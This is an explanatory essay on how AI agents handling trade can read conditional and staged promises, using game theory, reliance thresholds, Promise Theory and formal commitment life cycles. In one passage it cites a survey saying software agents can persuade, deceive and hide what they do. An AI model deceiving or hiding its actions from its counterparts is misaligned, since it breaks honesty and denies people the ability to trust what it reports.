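# How AI agents should interpret conditional and staged commitments from other agents

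## The problem facing an agent that receives a promise

An AI agent is a computer program that acts for a person or an organisation with some independence. It may look for goods, negotiate a price, place an order and pay. When two agents deal with each other, one (the promiser) often promises to do something later, and the other (the recipient) must decide whether to act as though it will happen.

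Many of these promises are conditional or staged. A conditional commitment is a promise to do something if a stated condition is met, such as "if you pay the deposit, I will hold the room". A staged commitment has several steps, and the later steps depend on the earlier ones. Promises in trade are often both.

Suppose a buyer's agent needs goods worth 100 to its owner. A supplier's agent asks for 60 in advance and writes: "If you pay by Friday, I will reserve capacity, and once tests pass I will ship." Supplying the goods costs the supplier 40. A completed deal leaves the buyer 40 better off (100 − 60) and the supplier 20 better off (60 − 40), but the supplier could take the money and do nothing.

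| What happens | Buyer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer does not pay | 0 | 0 |
| The buyer pays and the supplier ships | 40 | 20 |
| The buyer pays and the supplier keeps the money | −60 | 60 |

### Four questions

The buyer's agent has to answer four questions that are easy to confuse: what the supplier's agent promised, whether the supplier will want to keep the promise, whether it can, and how much to risk on the promise.

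The supplier's agent's promise is less clear than it looks. The agent has not named the tests, said who runs them, given a shipping date, or offered to return the 60 if the tests fail. Even "if" is ambiguous, since a listener may hear it as "only if".

Once the supplier has the money, whether it chooses to ship depends on what it gains by shipping or not shipping. If a program makes that choice, it picks the action that scores best against the objective its designer or owner gave it. Whether the supplier can ship depends on factories, stock and permissions. For instance, its agent may have offered capacity that its owner never authorised it to offer. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when many AI systems interact, lists both strategic incentives and incompetence among the reasons one party may be unable to trust another to do its part.

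The buyer can learn little about the supplier's abilities from evidence about its motives, or vice versa. A penalty for non-delivery gives a reluctant supplier a reason to ship, but it doesn't help if the supplier has no factory. A visit to the factory confirms that the machines exist, but doesn't show what the owner plans to do with the buyer's money. The buyer controls only how much it stakes, and can pay everything, offer to pay part, or walk away.

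### Promises, threats, predictions and intentions

Before any of that, the recipient has to recognise a promise as a promise. The supplier's agent could use the future tense to do four quite different things:

- Promise: "If you pay by Friday, I will reserve capacity."
- Threat: "If you do not pay by Friday, I will give your place to your competitor."
- Prediction: "We shall probably have spare capacity next week."
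- Statement of present intention: "I plan to ship on Monday, but I am not promising to."

A sentence's grammar does not settle whether it is a prediction, a command or a threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be any of the three.

According to the philosopher John Searle, a speaker who makes a promise undertakes an obligation to do something, and this distinguishes promises from other statements. Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, explains what this obligation adds to a prediction or an announced decision. An organiser wants to know whether to keep someone a seat on the coach to a demonstration. If the person predicts that he will come, he must be sincere, have reasonable grounds, and warn the organiser if he later learns that he will not be there, but he does not have to go. Much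 the same duties apply if he announces that he has decided to go, and he can add "but I'm not promising" without making the announcement less useful to the organiser. He owes his attendance only if he promises, and then a timely warning does not release him from that obligation.

The promise is not necessarily the best evidence of the three about what the speaker will do. In another of Owens's cases, a man assures a friend that he will miss a party because his doctor says the side effects of a vaccine will keep him in bed for 48 hours. His assurance is better evidence that he will stay away than a declaration of intent would be, yet he is free to go if the doctor turns out to be wrong. A promise can also be binding when it is poor evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) includes a case from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon in which a "profligate pal" has broken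 so many promises that his friend no longer expects him to keep the next one. Most people would still say that he owes what he promised.

A promise is both a statement of what the promiser owes and evidence, good or bad, about what will happen. A buyer's agent confuses the two if it records "the supplier will ship" as a known fact, or if it doubts that the supplier will deliver and concludes that the supplier owes it nothing.

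Threats need separate treatment because recipients hope that promises will be carried out and that threats will not. Schiller argues in *Is that a threat?* that a threat aims to change the conditions under which someone else makes a decision, which distinguishes it from a mere announcement. Suppose some friends cannot agree on a film, and one of them says "I'm going home." If buying tickets for the film he prefers would keep him there, he has made a threat. If he has just remembered that he left the oven on, he has made an announcement, because he will leave whichever film they choose. Some messages combine a threat with a promise. A criminal who locks a victim's files and demands a ransom also has to promise to restore them, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that such attacks become more effective if the criminal can make that promise believable.

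### When paying is worthwhile

Suppose the buyer's agent has read the message correctly and regards it as a promise. Let *p* be the probability, given everything the agent knows, that the goods arrive after it pays. Paying brings a gain of 40 with probability *p* and a loss of 60 with probability 1 − *p*. Not paying brings nothing. On average, then, paying is worthwhile if

40*p* > 60(1 − *p*), which gives 100*p* > 60, or *p* > 0.6.

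This figure, 0.6, is the reliance threshold, the probability of performance above which acting on a promise pays. The 60 the buyer stands to lose is its exposure. In general, if a kept promise brings a gain *G* and a broken one costs an exposure *L*, the threshold is *L*/(*G* + *L*). A buyer that values the goods at 80 gains only 20 from a completed deal, so its threshold rises to 60/80, or 0.75, even though the supplier's reliability has not changed.

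Because *p* covers every way in which delivery can fail, the buyer must multiply the probability that the supplier will want to ship by the probability that a willing supplier could. Suppose the buyer puts these at 80% and 70%. Each is comfortably above the threshold, but their product is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is below it, so the buyer should not pay.

The calculation assumes that failure costs the whole 60 and that the buyer cares only about average results. A buyer that would be ruined by losing 60 should ask for better odds. The calculation also assumes accurate inputs, which the promiser has a strong reason to distort. The sociologist James Coleman treated the decision to trust as a function of expected gain and loss. Gabbay and Leenders, in *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust*, show how recruiters for network marketing schemes change recruits' views of both, telling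 stories that turn the drawback of involving friends and family into a benefit. A buyer's agent should therefore estimate its gain and possible loss from its own accounts, not from the supplier's message.

### Why a selfish supplier would not ship

The threshold is how large *p* must be, but to estimate *p* itself, the buyer has to consider the deal from the supplier's side. In the simplest case, which is discouraging, the supplier cares only about its own payoff, the two will never deal again, no court or trading platform will enforce the promise, and the buyer knows all this.

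Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that affect one another, usually analyzes such cases by backward induction, which starts at the last decision and works back to the first. The supplier decides last. Once it has the 60, it ends up with 20 if it ships and 60 if it does not, so it does not ship. The buyer can foresee this and knows it would lose 60 by paying and nothing by refusing, so it does not pay. Both sides finish with 0, although a completed deal would have given the buyer 40 and the supplier 20.

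This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. "Pay" together with "ship" is not an equilibrium, because the supplier would gain 40 by switching.

Some Nash equilibria depend on threats that the speaker would not carry out. In the cinema example, the friend might say he will go home if the others choose the film he dislikes, even though he would rather watch any film with them than go home. If they believe him and value his company more than their own choice of film, they give way. Nobody then has a reason to change course, and his threat is never tested. But if they bought tickets for the film he dislikes, he would stay. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such bluffs by requiring each player's strategy to be the best one from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never reach. Backward induction finds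 these equilibria in games that must end and in which everyone sees the earlier moves. Subgame perfection is the right test for the recipient of a promise, because a buyer who pays brings the supplier to the point where it must choose whether to perform.

The supplier's message played no part in this reasoning. It was cheap talk, a statement that costs nothing to make and does not bind the speaker. A supplier would like the buyer to believe the message whether it means to ship or to keep the 60, so the buyer learns little from it. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) write in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that cheap talk tends to work better the closer the parties' preferences are, and that it is pointless when their interests are wholly opposed. When interests partly align, some cheap talk deserves belief even though nobody enforces it.

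The supplier would ship if keeping the money cost it more than 40, because it would then be left with less than the 20 it earns by delivering. The cost might be a penalty or the loss of future orders. A promise with such a cost attached is a binding commitment, meaning one that the promiser cannot break, or can break only at a set cost. The supplier also gains from a penalty, because it earns 20 instead of 0 and never has to pay the penalty.

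Or the supplier may not be selfish in the sense assumed. A buyer dealing with strangers rarely knows their motives, so *p* can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If more than 60% of suppliers keep their word even when it is against their interests, and those suppliers can all deliver, paying a supplier picked at random is a reasonable bet.

Payment on delivery would shift the risk to the supplier. The buyer would hold the goods and be tempted to keep the 60, while the supplier would risk 40 to gain 20. The supplier's threshold is 40/60, about 0.67, which is higher than the buyer's was. Thomas Hobbes described the same problem in the seventeenth century: "he that performeth first, has no assurance the other will perform after". He thought that only a power able to compel performance could solve it. David Hume, whose account also appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on promises,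 put more weight on the interest that people come to see they share in keeping their word.

### Why the problem arises for AI agents

In the supplier's deal only one side has the chance to cheat. The prisoner's dilemma gives the temptation to both. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and receive these payoffs (the row player's first):

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
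| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player whose opponent cooperates earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the opponent defects, the player earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each by cooperating. Dafoe and colleagues use the game to show that cooperation can fail even between agents who understand each other perfectly, simply because they cannot commit themselves.

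A commitment to cooperate helps only if it is conditional. If one player commits to cooperate whatever the other does, the other defects and gets 3. If one player instead commits to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates. The supplier's promise has this form, with payment as the condition, and if it were binding, the buyer could pay without worry.

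Dafoe and colleagues also separate unilateral commitments, which one agent can make alone, from multilateral ones, which take effect only when several parties consent. Unilateral unconditional commitments are the easiest to make. For example, a large firm can commit itself to a technical standard and leave others to follow. A unilateral conditional commitment is more powerful but much harder to construct, probably because the agent must commit to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. People mostly avoid this difficulty by making their conditional commitments jointly, in contracts. One exception is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, under which each participating US state undertakes to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, provided that enough other states do the same. Together, the states' separate commitments form something like a single joint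 agreement.

Human buyers and sellers seldom have to think about this problem, because credit cards and consumer protection law deal with many of the ways a sale can go wrong. Software agents may lack these protections. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* argues that they may attract little trust by default because they can persuade, deceive and hide what they do, and because whoever deploys them can run them from a distance and easily create or destroy them. A supplier's agent has little reason to protect its reputation if its owner can easily delete it.

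Software may also make the harder kind of commitment easier. Dafoe and colleagues point to smart contracts (programs that carry out agreed terms automatically) and trusted hardware as ways to have a machine carry out a conditional commitment, so that the promiser can no longer choose to break it. Such devices would be useful well beyond trade. One of their examples is a self-driving car that needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. The car in the next lane may be willing to make room, but only if the first car commits to moving on rather than staying in front of it. In February 2025, however, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* described agents with commitment powers as "not yet widespread".

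## What a conditional promise says

The buyer's agent must know what keeping the supplier's promise would involve before it can estimate how likely the supplier is to keep it. The supplier's agent wrote, "If you pay by Friday, I will reserve capacity, and once tests pass I will ship," and the first difficulty is how to interpret "if."

### From "if" to "only if"

A supplier might promise a buyer, "If you pay, I will ship." In logic, "if P, then Q" rules out only the case in which P happens and Q does not. The supplier therefore breaks its promise only if the buyer pays and the supplier does not ship. If the buyer does not pay, shipping and not shipping are both consistent with the promise.

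Most people would also conclude that without payment there will be no goods. In 1971 the linguists Geis and Zwicky illustrated this inference with the sentence "If you mow the lawn, I will give you five dollars", which normally suggests that the listener won't get the money without mowing. Linguists call the step from "if" to "if and only if" conditional perfection. Context can remove this inference, so it is not part of the literal meaning. In *Experimenting with (Conditional) Perfection*, Cariani and Rips imagine that the speaker makes the mowing offer just after saying "If you tidy your room, I will give you five dollars." The listener then has two ways to earn the money and no longer concludes that mowing is necessary.

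Promises tend to invite the inference more strongly than ordinary statements do. A speaker who offers a reward wants to change what the listener does, and a reward the listener will get anyway won't do that. Beller (2002), in *Conditional Promises and Threats*, gave 40 students in Freiburg a story about two schoolboys, one of whom offers to help with the other's homework in return for the loan of a bike. Some students read a version with a threat instead, or with the roles exchanged. Asked to choose the best of three possible implications of the boy's statement, 85% chose the one that negated both halves (no bike, no help), and 12.5% chose the one that swapped them (if help, then bike). Because the students had to choose one, the result shows which inference they found most natural, but not how many would have drawn it unprompted.

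Beller also asked what the speaker owes, using stories about lending comics and smashing toys. When the listener had done his or her part, 67.5% of the students said that the speaker had to reciprocate, and the other 32.5% said they could not tell. When the listener had not, 77.5% said that the speaker owed nothing. Half of the students thought the speaker could still choose to cooperate, and 22.5% thought not. By the same reasoning, a supplier who says "If you pay, I will ship" may withhold goods from a buyer who has not paid, but has not promised to withhold them.

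A buyer can therefore safely infer that it should not count on getting goods without paying. But it can't safely rely on an implied "only" when it needs the supplier to refrain from something. "Once tests pass I will ship" does not literally rule out shipping before the tests, so the arrival of a crate doesn't show that the goods passed. If untested parts would be dangerous, the buyer needs the supplier to promise "I will ship only once tests pass". If the buyer's payment will arrive on Monday instead of Friday, it should also ask whether the supplier will still ship, because the supplier might be happy to accept a late payment.

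Asking another agent how a result could come about may not settle whether "if" in its answer means "only if". According to one theory, people read "if" as "only if" when they take a conditional as a complete answer to that question. Cariani and Rips tested this on psychology students, using ordinary statements because promises already suggest "only if". In one example, Mary says, "If John understood Chapter 5, then John did well on the test." The students learned that John did well and had to decide whether Mary's statement implied that he understood Chapter 5. In some versions, they read that they had first asked Mary, "What are all the ways John could manage to do well on the test?" The question made no reliable difference, even when the students also read that Mary knew all the ways and was willing to share them. The inference became much more common when Mary added, "That is the ONLY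 way John could have done well on the test."

These experiments had only 32 or 33 participants each, so they could have missed a modest effect. Still, a buyer's agent that needs an exclusive condition should get the supplier's agent to write "only if" rather than rely on having asked a pointed enough question.

### What the supplier left open

Even with "only" added, "once tests pass I will ship" leaves a good deal unsettled.

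A conditional promise can leave open who controls the condition. If the supplier runs the tests, it can avoid ever owing a shipment by never testing, and on a literal reading it will have kept its promise. If an outside laboratory runs them, the supplier has less control, but it may still have to send samples. If the tests need a specification from the buyer, the buyer could be delaying its own order.

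The parties may also disagree about whether the goods passed. If 97 units out of 100 work, the supplier's engineer might call this a pass and the buyer's engineer might not. *A static Theory of Promises* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2008), which applies the idea of promising to both people and machines, defines keeping a promise relative to an observer, so a promiser can judge a promise kept while the recipient judges it not kept. Whether a condition has been met also depends on the observer, so a recipient needs to know who will judge it and by what standard.

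"Once" means the shipment comes after the tests, but it gives no dates. The buyer needs one deadline for the tests and another for shipping after they pass. Without these deadlines, the buyer can't say on what day the supplier becomes late.

The promise also leaves open what counts as performance. "Ship" could mean handing the goods to a carrier or getting them to the buyer's warehouse, and the supplier has not mentioned a quantity. The supplier has probably also promised some things implicitly. *Decision Taking versus Promise Issuing* (Bergstra, 2013) gives the example of someone who promises to drive another person to the airport now, and so implicitly promises that he has a driving licence with him. Similarly, the supplier implies that it has the right to sell the goods. The buyer should ask about any implied promise that would be expensive to get wrong, since the supplier may not have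 thought about it.

Finally, circumstances may change. The textbook *Promise Theory* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2019) distinguishes among promises that the promiser breaks or withdraws, promises that expire, and promises that events beyond the promiser's control invalidate. The parties still have to agree which events invalidate a promise in this way. A factory fire probably does. A rise in the price of steel is more doubtful, and so is the owner's decision to replace the agent that made the promise with a newer one.

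A promise that dealt with all these points might read:

> I will send samples to the agreed laboratory by 1 June. If it certifies by 10 June that at least 98 of 100 units meet the attached specification, I will deliver 500 units to your warehouse by 17 June. Otherwise, I will not ship, and I will return your 60 by 12 June. A fire or flood at the factory extends these dates by up to 30 days, but a change in my costs does not.

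### Conditions inside conditions

The supplier's original message can also be read in two ways. On the sensible reading, both the reservation and the shipment depend on payment by Friday, and the shipment also requires the tests to pass. But "if you pay by Friday" could apply only to the reservation, in which case the supplier has separately promised to ship once tests pass, even to a buyer that has paid nothing. People are unlikely to read it that way, but a program that splits the message at the commas and stores each part as a separate rule might.

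Small changes in wording can affect what the supplier owes at each point:

| Wording | After payment | After payment and a pass |
|---|---|---|
| "If you pay, then if tests pass, I will ship." | Shipment if tests pass | Shipment |
| "If you pay and tests pass, I will ship." | Shipment if tests pass | Shipment |
| "If you pay, I will promise to ship." | A promise | A promise; shipment only if the supplier has made that promise |

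In standard logic, "if you pay, then if tests pass" and "if you pay and tests pass" are equivalent. The supplier breaks either promise only if the buyer pays, the goods pass and the supplier does not ship. People may still hear a difference, because the nested wording suggests that payment comes first and by itself commits the supplier not to withdraw while the tests are running. With the joint wording, a supplier could more plausibly claim that it was free to withdraw until both things had happened. A buyer that must pay before the tests should ask directly whether the supplier can withdraw after payment.

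"If you pay, I will promise to ship" is much weaker than "If you pay, I will ship." A supplier that takes the money and replies "I promise to ship" has kept its original commitment, although it now owes a shipment under the new promise. If it takes the money and stays silent, it has broken only its commitment to make a promise. It might also add conditions when it makes the promise, unless the original wording fixed the terms. "We will confirm your order when we receive payment" may well have this form, and a buyer's agent could easily mistakenly record it as a promise to deliver.

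### Promise Theory and other people's behaviour

The supplier's promise may depend on a laboratory that has promised the buyer nothing. Mark Burgess designed Promise Theory for such chains of independent agents, proposing it in 2004 while working on software that manages computers in data centres. Burgess (2026) states its basic rule in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*: "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself." A supplier can therefore promise to send samples to a laboratory, but not that the laboratory will test them.

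In this theory a promise announces an intention and is neither a guarantee nor an obligation. *Quantitative Promise Theory* (Burgess, 2026) argues that the conditional offer "if the book arrives, I will read it by Monday" is "not yet a promise". To complete it, the speaker must also promise something about the condition.

*Promise Theory* sets out rules for doing so. Write "ship | pass" for "I will ship, given a pass". The rules then work as follows:

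- (ship | pass) + a promise that the goods have passed = ship
- (ship | pass) + a promise that the goods have not passed = nothing
- (ship | pass) + a promise to obtain the pass from someone else ≈ ship

In the first two cases the supplier itself vouches for the condition, so its promise becomes either unconditional or empty. The last case covers conditions that depend on a third party, which are acceptable if and only if the promiser also undertakes to get what it needs from that party. The sign is ≈ and not = because the buyer may trust the promise less when it relies on an outsider. For the chain to work, the laboratory must also promise its services to the supplier. Even then, Burgess treats the result as a promise of best effort, which does not guarantee the outcome.

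If a supplier says "I will ship once the laboratory certifies the goods" but has not promised to contact a laboratory, nobody has taken responsibility for getting the certificate. The same problem can arise when the condition depends on the buyer. A supplier that promises to ship on payment should also promise to accept the payment, or it could avoid having to ship by refusing the money.

It also matters who makes the promise. *Promise Theory* describes two ways to model a book order. In the first, the bookshop promises the reader a book, provided that the post office delivers it, and takes responsibility for using the post office. In the second, the bookshop promises the post office to hand over the book, and the post office promises the reader to deliver the book if it receives it. If all goes well, the reader gets the same parcel either way. But if the bookshop never sends the book in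 the second model, neither party has broken a promise to the reader, because the bookshop made the reader no promise and the post office promised delivery only if it received the book.

Two conditional promises can also block each other. If the supplier says "I will ship if you pay" and the buyer says "I will pay if you ship", both can wait forever without breaking their promises. Bergstra and Burgess call this a deadlock, and it ends only when one side drops its condition and goes first.

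On the ordinary view, a conditional offer is already a promise. A supplier that offers to ship on payment has bound itself, and once the buyer pays, it must ship without having to promise anything further. If the supplier took the 60 and then explained that it had made only an offer, most buyers would feel cheated. Bergstra and Burgess themselves cite Stoljar, who argues that any offer must be a promise. Beller's students were also closer to the ordinary view, since none of them said that the speaker owed nothing after the listener had cooperated.

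Part of the disagreement is over the word "promise". Burgess calls a conditional promise "not yet a promise", while the 2019 textbook says only that it is not *assessable* until someone has also promised the state of the condition. The textbook's claim is reasonable as a point about evidence, because a buyer that knows nothing about the tests can't tell from "once tests pass I will ship" whether goods are coming. But it is a poor guide to what the supplier owes. A buyer's agent that took Burgess's stronger claim literally would record no commitment, and would have no record to support a complaint if the goods passed and the supplier still kept them. The agent should record the conditional commitment as it stands and use Promise Theory to look for missing promises about the condition.

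### Why a promiser may prefer to be vague

Some promises are vague for innocent reasons. The supplier may not know when the laboratory will have time, or the two agents may use the same words differently. One agent might use "tests" for a software check that takes a minute, and the other for a safety inspection that takes a month. Burgess describes a trade-off between a small vocabulary, which allows precise meanings but can express little, and a large one, which allows more explanation but also more misunderstanding.

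A promiser can also be vague on purpose. A supplier that promises delivery "soon after testing" can keep claiming to be on time, which it couldn't do after missing a stated date such as 17 June. A promiser can also use vague wording to mislead without saying anything the recipient could later prove false, which is safer for its reputation than lying.

*Hiding an inconvenient truth* (Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, 2011) studies the motive to hide information in a two-player game. A leader decides whether to contribute to a shared project, and then a follower does the same. Only the leader knows whether the project's value is low, intermediate or high.

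An invented example shows how the motive arises. Suppose each of two players has 1 to keep or contribute, and each contribution returns 0, 0.75 or 1.5 to both players, with equal probability. A player does better to contribute when the return is 1.5 and to keep when it is 0, whatever the other player does. At 0.75, the players face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets back only 0.75 from its own contribution of 1, but if both contribute, each ends up with 1.5, instead of the 1 each has if neither does.

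If the leader can't speak, she contributes when the value is intermediate or high. A follower who sees her contribute expects a return of (0.75 + 1.5)/2 = 1.125, so he contributes too. If she can speak and truthfully announces that the value is intermediate, the follower keeps his 1, because contributing would return only 0.75. Contributing alone would also return her only 0.75, so she keeps her money too, and both finish with 1 instead of the 1.5 they would get by both contributing. To avoid this, she could lie and say that the value is high, or say only that it is not low, which is true but vague.

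In this example, both players do better with vagueness than with precision, so a vague speaker is not necessarily exploiting the listener. But the leader's plan may fail, because if the value were high, she could say so. A follower who notices this will suspect that "not low" means "intermediate". The recipient of a vague promise can likewise ask how a promiser with good news would have worded it.

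### Weighing several readings

Suppose the buyer's agent can't tell which of three things the supplier means by "once tests pass I will ship". For each meaning, it estimates the probability that the supplier meant it and the probability that the goods would then arrive in time. The figures are again invented.

| What the supplier means | Probability of this meaning | Chance that goods arrive in time |
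|---|---|---|
| A laboratory tests the goods by a fixed date | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The supplier tests them by a fixed date | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The supplier tests them whenever it likes | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The overall chance of delivery is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.45 + 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.70.

The 0.70 chance that the goods arrive in time is above the buyer's reliance threshold of 0.6. If goods that arrive in time are worth 100 and late goods are worth nothing, paying 60 gives an expected gain of 0.70 × 100 − 60 = 10. An agent that adopted the most likely meaning would have used 0.9 and expected a gain of 30. If one of the meanings included a refund after failed tests, the buyer would have to reduce the loss under that meaning before averaging.

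The buyer has to ask what the supplier owes, because the 0.70 does not settle it. Given an honest answer, the buyer would pay if a laboratory was to do the tests, for an average gain of 30, or if the supplier was to do them by a fixed date, for a gain of 10. It would refuse if there was no date, and so avoid an average loss of 40. On the same figures, its expected gain would rise to 0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 18, which is 8 more than without the answer. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the time and fees involved are worth less than 8.

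The supplier might instead reply, "Testing is proceeding normally." Suppose the buyer thinks that a supplier that has arranged a laboratory test would be this evasive 10% of the time, one with its own fixed date 50% of the time, and one with no date 90% of the time. Multiplying these figures by the original probabilities gives 0.05, 0.15 and 0.18, which add up to 0.38. Dividing each by 0.38 gives the new probabilities of the three meanings, about 0.13, 0.39 and 0.47. The chance of delivery falls to

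(0.05 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.7 + 0.18 × 0.2) / 0.38 ≈ 0.49.

That is below the threshold, so the buyer should not pay unless it gets a clearer answer.

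## How a commitment changes state and who may end it

Once the buyer's agent knows what a promise means, it has to track the promise, because payments, test results and later messages all change what the supplier owes. The rules for tracking promises come from research on multi-agent systems, in which programs acting for different parties deal with one another.

The computer scientist Munindar Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, described a commitment as a relation between four things: the agent that owes something (the debtor), the agent that can claim it (the creditor), what the debtor has to bring about, and the group whose rules apply. The group might be an online marketplace, which would also settle disputes between the other two. Later papers usually leave out the group and add the condition on which the promise depends:

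C(debtor, creditor, condition, act)

The debtor makes the promise and the creditor receives it, so a supplier's promise to a buyer, "If you pay, I will ship", is written as C(supplier, buyer, buyer pays, supplier ships).

### From promise to performance

Singh listed six operations on commitments: create, discharge, cancel, release, delegate and assign. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* describes a life cycle that also covers promises that lapse and promises that the promiser breaks. Together they give the following changes:

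| Change | Who makes it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The promiser | The commitment comes into force |
| Detach | Whoever makes the condition true | The promiser now owes the act |
| Discharge | The promiser, by doing the act | The commitment ends, kept |
| Release | The recipient, or the group | The commitment ends, neither kept nor broken |
| Cancel | The promiser | The commitment ends, and is broken if it was already detached |
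| Delegate | Usually the promiser | Another agent takes on the commitment |
| Assign | The recipient, or the group | The promiser owes the act to another agent |
| Expire | Nobody: the condition can no longer come true | The commitment ends with nothing owed |
| Violate | The promiser, by not doing an act it owes | The commitment is broken |

Release and cancellation can look alike, since both end a commitment before the promiser has done anything. If the buyer writes "We no longer need the goods", it releases the supplier, which has done nothing wrong. If the supplier writes "We can no longer supply you", it cancels, which breaks its promise only if it already owed the goods.

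Researchers disagree about whether a promiser that delegates a commitment remains responsible for it. *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution* (Yolum and Singh, 2002) treats delegation as removing the old commitment and creating a new one with a new promiser. A buyer whose supplier passes the order to a subcontractor would then have a claim only against the subcontractor. In Singh's course slides, *Service-Oriented Computing* (2019), the original promiser remains ultimately responsible. That is safer for the buyer, which chose the supplier and may know nothing about the subcontractor.

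On the sensible reading, the supplier's original message creates two commitments:

- C(supplier, buyer, payment by Friday, reservation)
- C(supplier, buyer, payment by Friday and passed tests, shipment)

If all goes well, they change as follows:

| Event | Reservation | Shipment |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier sends the message | Conditional on payment | Conditional on payment and tests |
| The buyer pays on Thursday | Detached | Conditional on tests |
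| The supplier reserves capacity | Discharged | Conditional on tests |
| The tests pass | Discharged | Detached |
| The supplier ships | Discharged | Discharged |

If Friday passes without payment, both commitments expire. If the supplier refuses to ship after the tests pass, it violates the second.

The buyer is in a weak position after it pays and before the tests end. It has handed over 60, the supplier has kept its first commitment, and the second is still conditional. If the supplier cancels then, the shipping commitment counts as terminated under the life cycle, not violated, so the supplier could keep the money without breaking its promise to ship. Singh's 1999 scheme lets a group restrict when a promiser may cancel. Yolum and Singh note that a promiser that cancels usually takes on a new commitment to make up for the old one. The buyer's agent could ask for such a commitment in advance: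 C(supplier, buyer, buyer has paid and supplier cancels, supplier returns the 60).

Yolum and Singh also give a simple test for default. If an unconditional commitment is still open when a deal is over, that is evidence that somebody has not complied. The test requires a point at which the deal is over, and the supplier's message does not provide one because it has no shipping date.

### Why the conditional form is basic

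Yolum and Singh treated conditional and unconditional commitments as separate kinds. When the condition came true, the conditional commitment ended and an unconditional one replaced it. *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* (Singh, 2008) simplified this by making the conditional form basic. An unconditional commitment is then one whose condition is already true, so "I will ship" becomes C(supplier, buyer, true, supplier ships).

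One set of rules can then follow a promise from beginning to end. Write C(*r*, *u*) for a commitment to bring about *u* if *r* holds, leaving out the names of the parties. Singh's rules include these:

- **Detachment:** C(*r* and *s*, *u*) together with *r* gives C(*s*, *u*).
- **Discharge:** once *u* holds, C(*r*, *u*) no longer does.
- **No empty promises:** if *r* by itself guarantees *u*, there is no commitment C(*r*, *u*).

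Singh illustrates detachment with a pharmacy that promises medicine to a customer who pays and shows a prescription. Once the customer shows the prescription, the pharmacy is committed to supplying the medicine on payment alone. Likewise, in the supplier's deal, payment turns C(payment and passed tests, shipment) into C(passed tests, shipment), and the test result then turns that into C(true, shipment). The last rule excludes promises such as "If the goods reach you, I will have shipped them", which the supplier cannot break.

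Some earlier systems deleted a commitment as soon as its condition came true. Singh rejects that as a rule of logic. An unconditional commitment has the condition "true", which always holds, so the rule would delete every unconditional commitment. The supplier would stop owing the goods as soon as the tests passed. A program may still drop the old conditional entry to save space, since C(true, shipment) already implies it.

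Detachment works best with conditions that stay true once they become true, such as "the buyer has paid." A condition like "the buyer has 60 in its account" works less well because the money may be gone by the time the tests pass, and the two conditions would then never be true at the same time. Singh suggests limiting commitments to lasting conditions as an easy way to keep delays and the order in which messages arrive from affecting them.

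### Public commitments and private intentions

Singh writes in *Commitments for MAS* that in traditional AI work, "commitment" meant a single agent's commitment to a belief or a course of action, rather than something one agent owes another. Planning researchers in the 1970s advised keeping such commitments to a minimum to keep the agent's options open.

If "I will ship" creates a public commitment, anyone with the messages and proof of delivery can work out whether the supplier kept its word. If a designer instead defined promises in the same private way, "I will ship" would mean only that the supplier intended to ship. Neither the buyer nor the marketplace can inspect the supplier's intentions, so if no goods arrived, nobody could disprove the supplier's claim that it had meant to ship when it wrote the message.

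*An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2019) applies this idea to the design of software agents. The part of the program that works out what the parties owe may use only the messages its agent has sent or received and what follows from them, so the agent's beliefs have no effect. In the paper's example, a buyer that accepts an offer commits to paying the price by a set date if the seller delivers by a set date. An arbitrator could draw the same conclusion from the same messages.

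Defining promises as intentions also causes trouble with guarantees. For example, a vendor might promise a refund if its product fails. Singh argues in a 2008 paper that, under Khan and Lespérance's definition, this vendor could not also intend to avoid failure unless it was certain to succeed. But then the guarantee would be pointless. Customers want vendors both to try to avoid failure and to give refunds when their products fail.

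Still, a record of public commitments looks the same for two suppliers that send identical messages, even if one delivers 90% of the time and the other 10%. The buyer's agent needs other evidence to tell them apart, and their past violations would be a good start.

The record can also be wrong about the facts, since a supplier can report a shipment that never left the warehouse. In Singh's 1999 account, whether a promiser has kept a commitment depends on what happened, so the false report does not discharge the commitment. But the buyer's agent will record a discharge unless it checks the report.

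### When the two sides' records differ

Each agent usually keeps its own record of commitments, based on the messages it has seen. Because messages take time to arrive, these records can differ. Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, call two agents aligned if the promiser infers every commitment that the recipient infers. They see no harm in the promiser thinking it owes something the recipient isn't expecting.

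In one of their examples, a bookseller called Bookie deals with a customer called Alice:

1. Bookie offers Alice a book for $12, and she receives the offer. Both record that he will owe her the book if she pays.
2. Alice sends the $12. She now records that Bookie owes her the book.
3. Before the money arrives, Bookie sends a cancellation. He now records no commitment.
4. The money reaches Bookie. He regards it as late, so he still records no commitment.
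5. The cancellation reaches Alice. She has already paid, so she disregards it and still records that he owes her the book.

Neither of them has lied or misread anything. Waiting won't help either, because no more messages are on their way.

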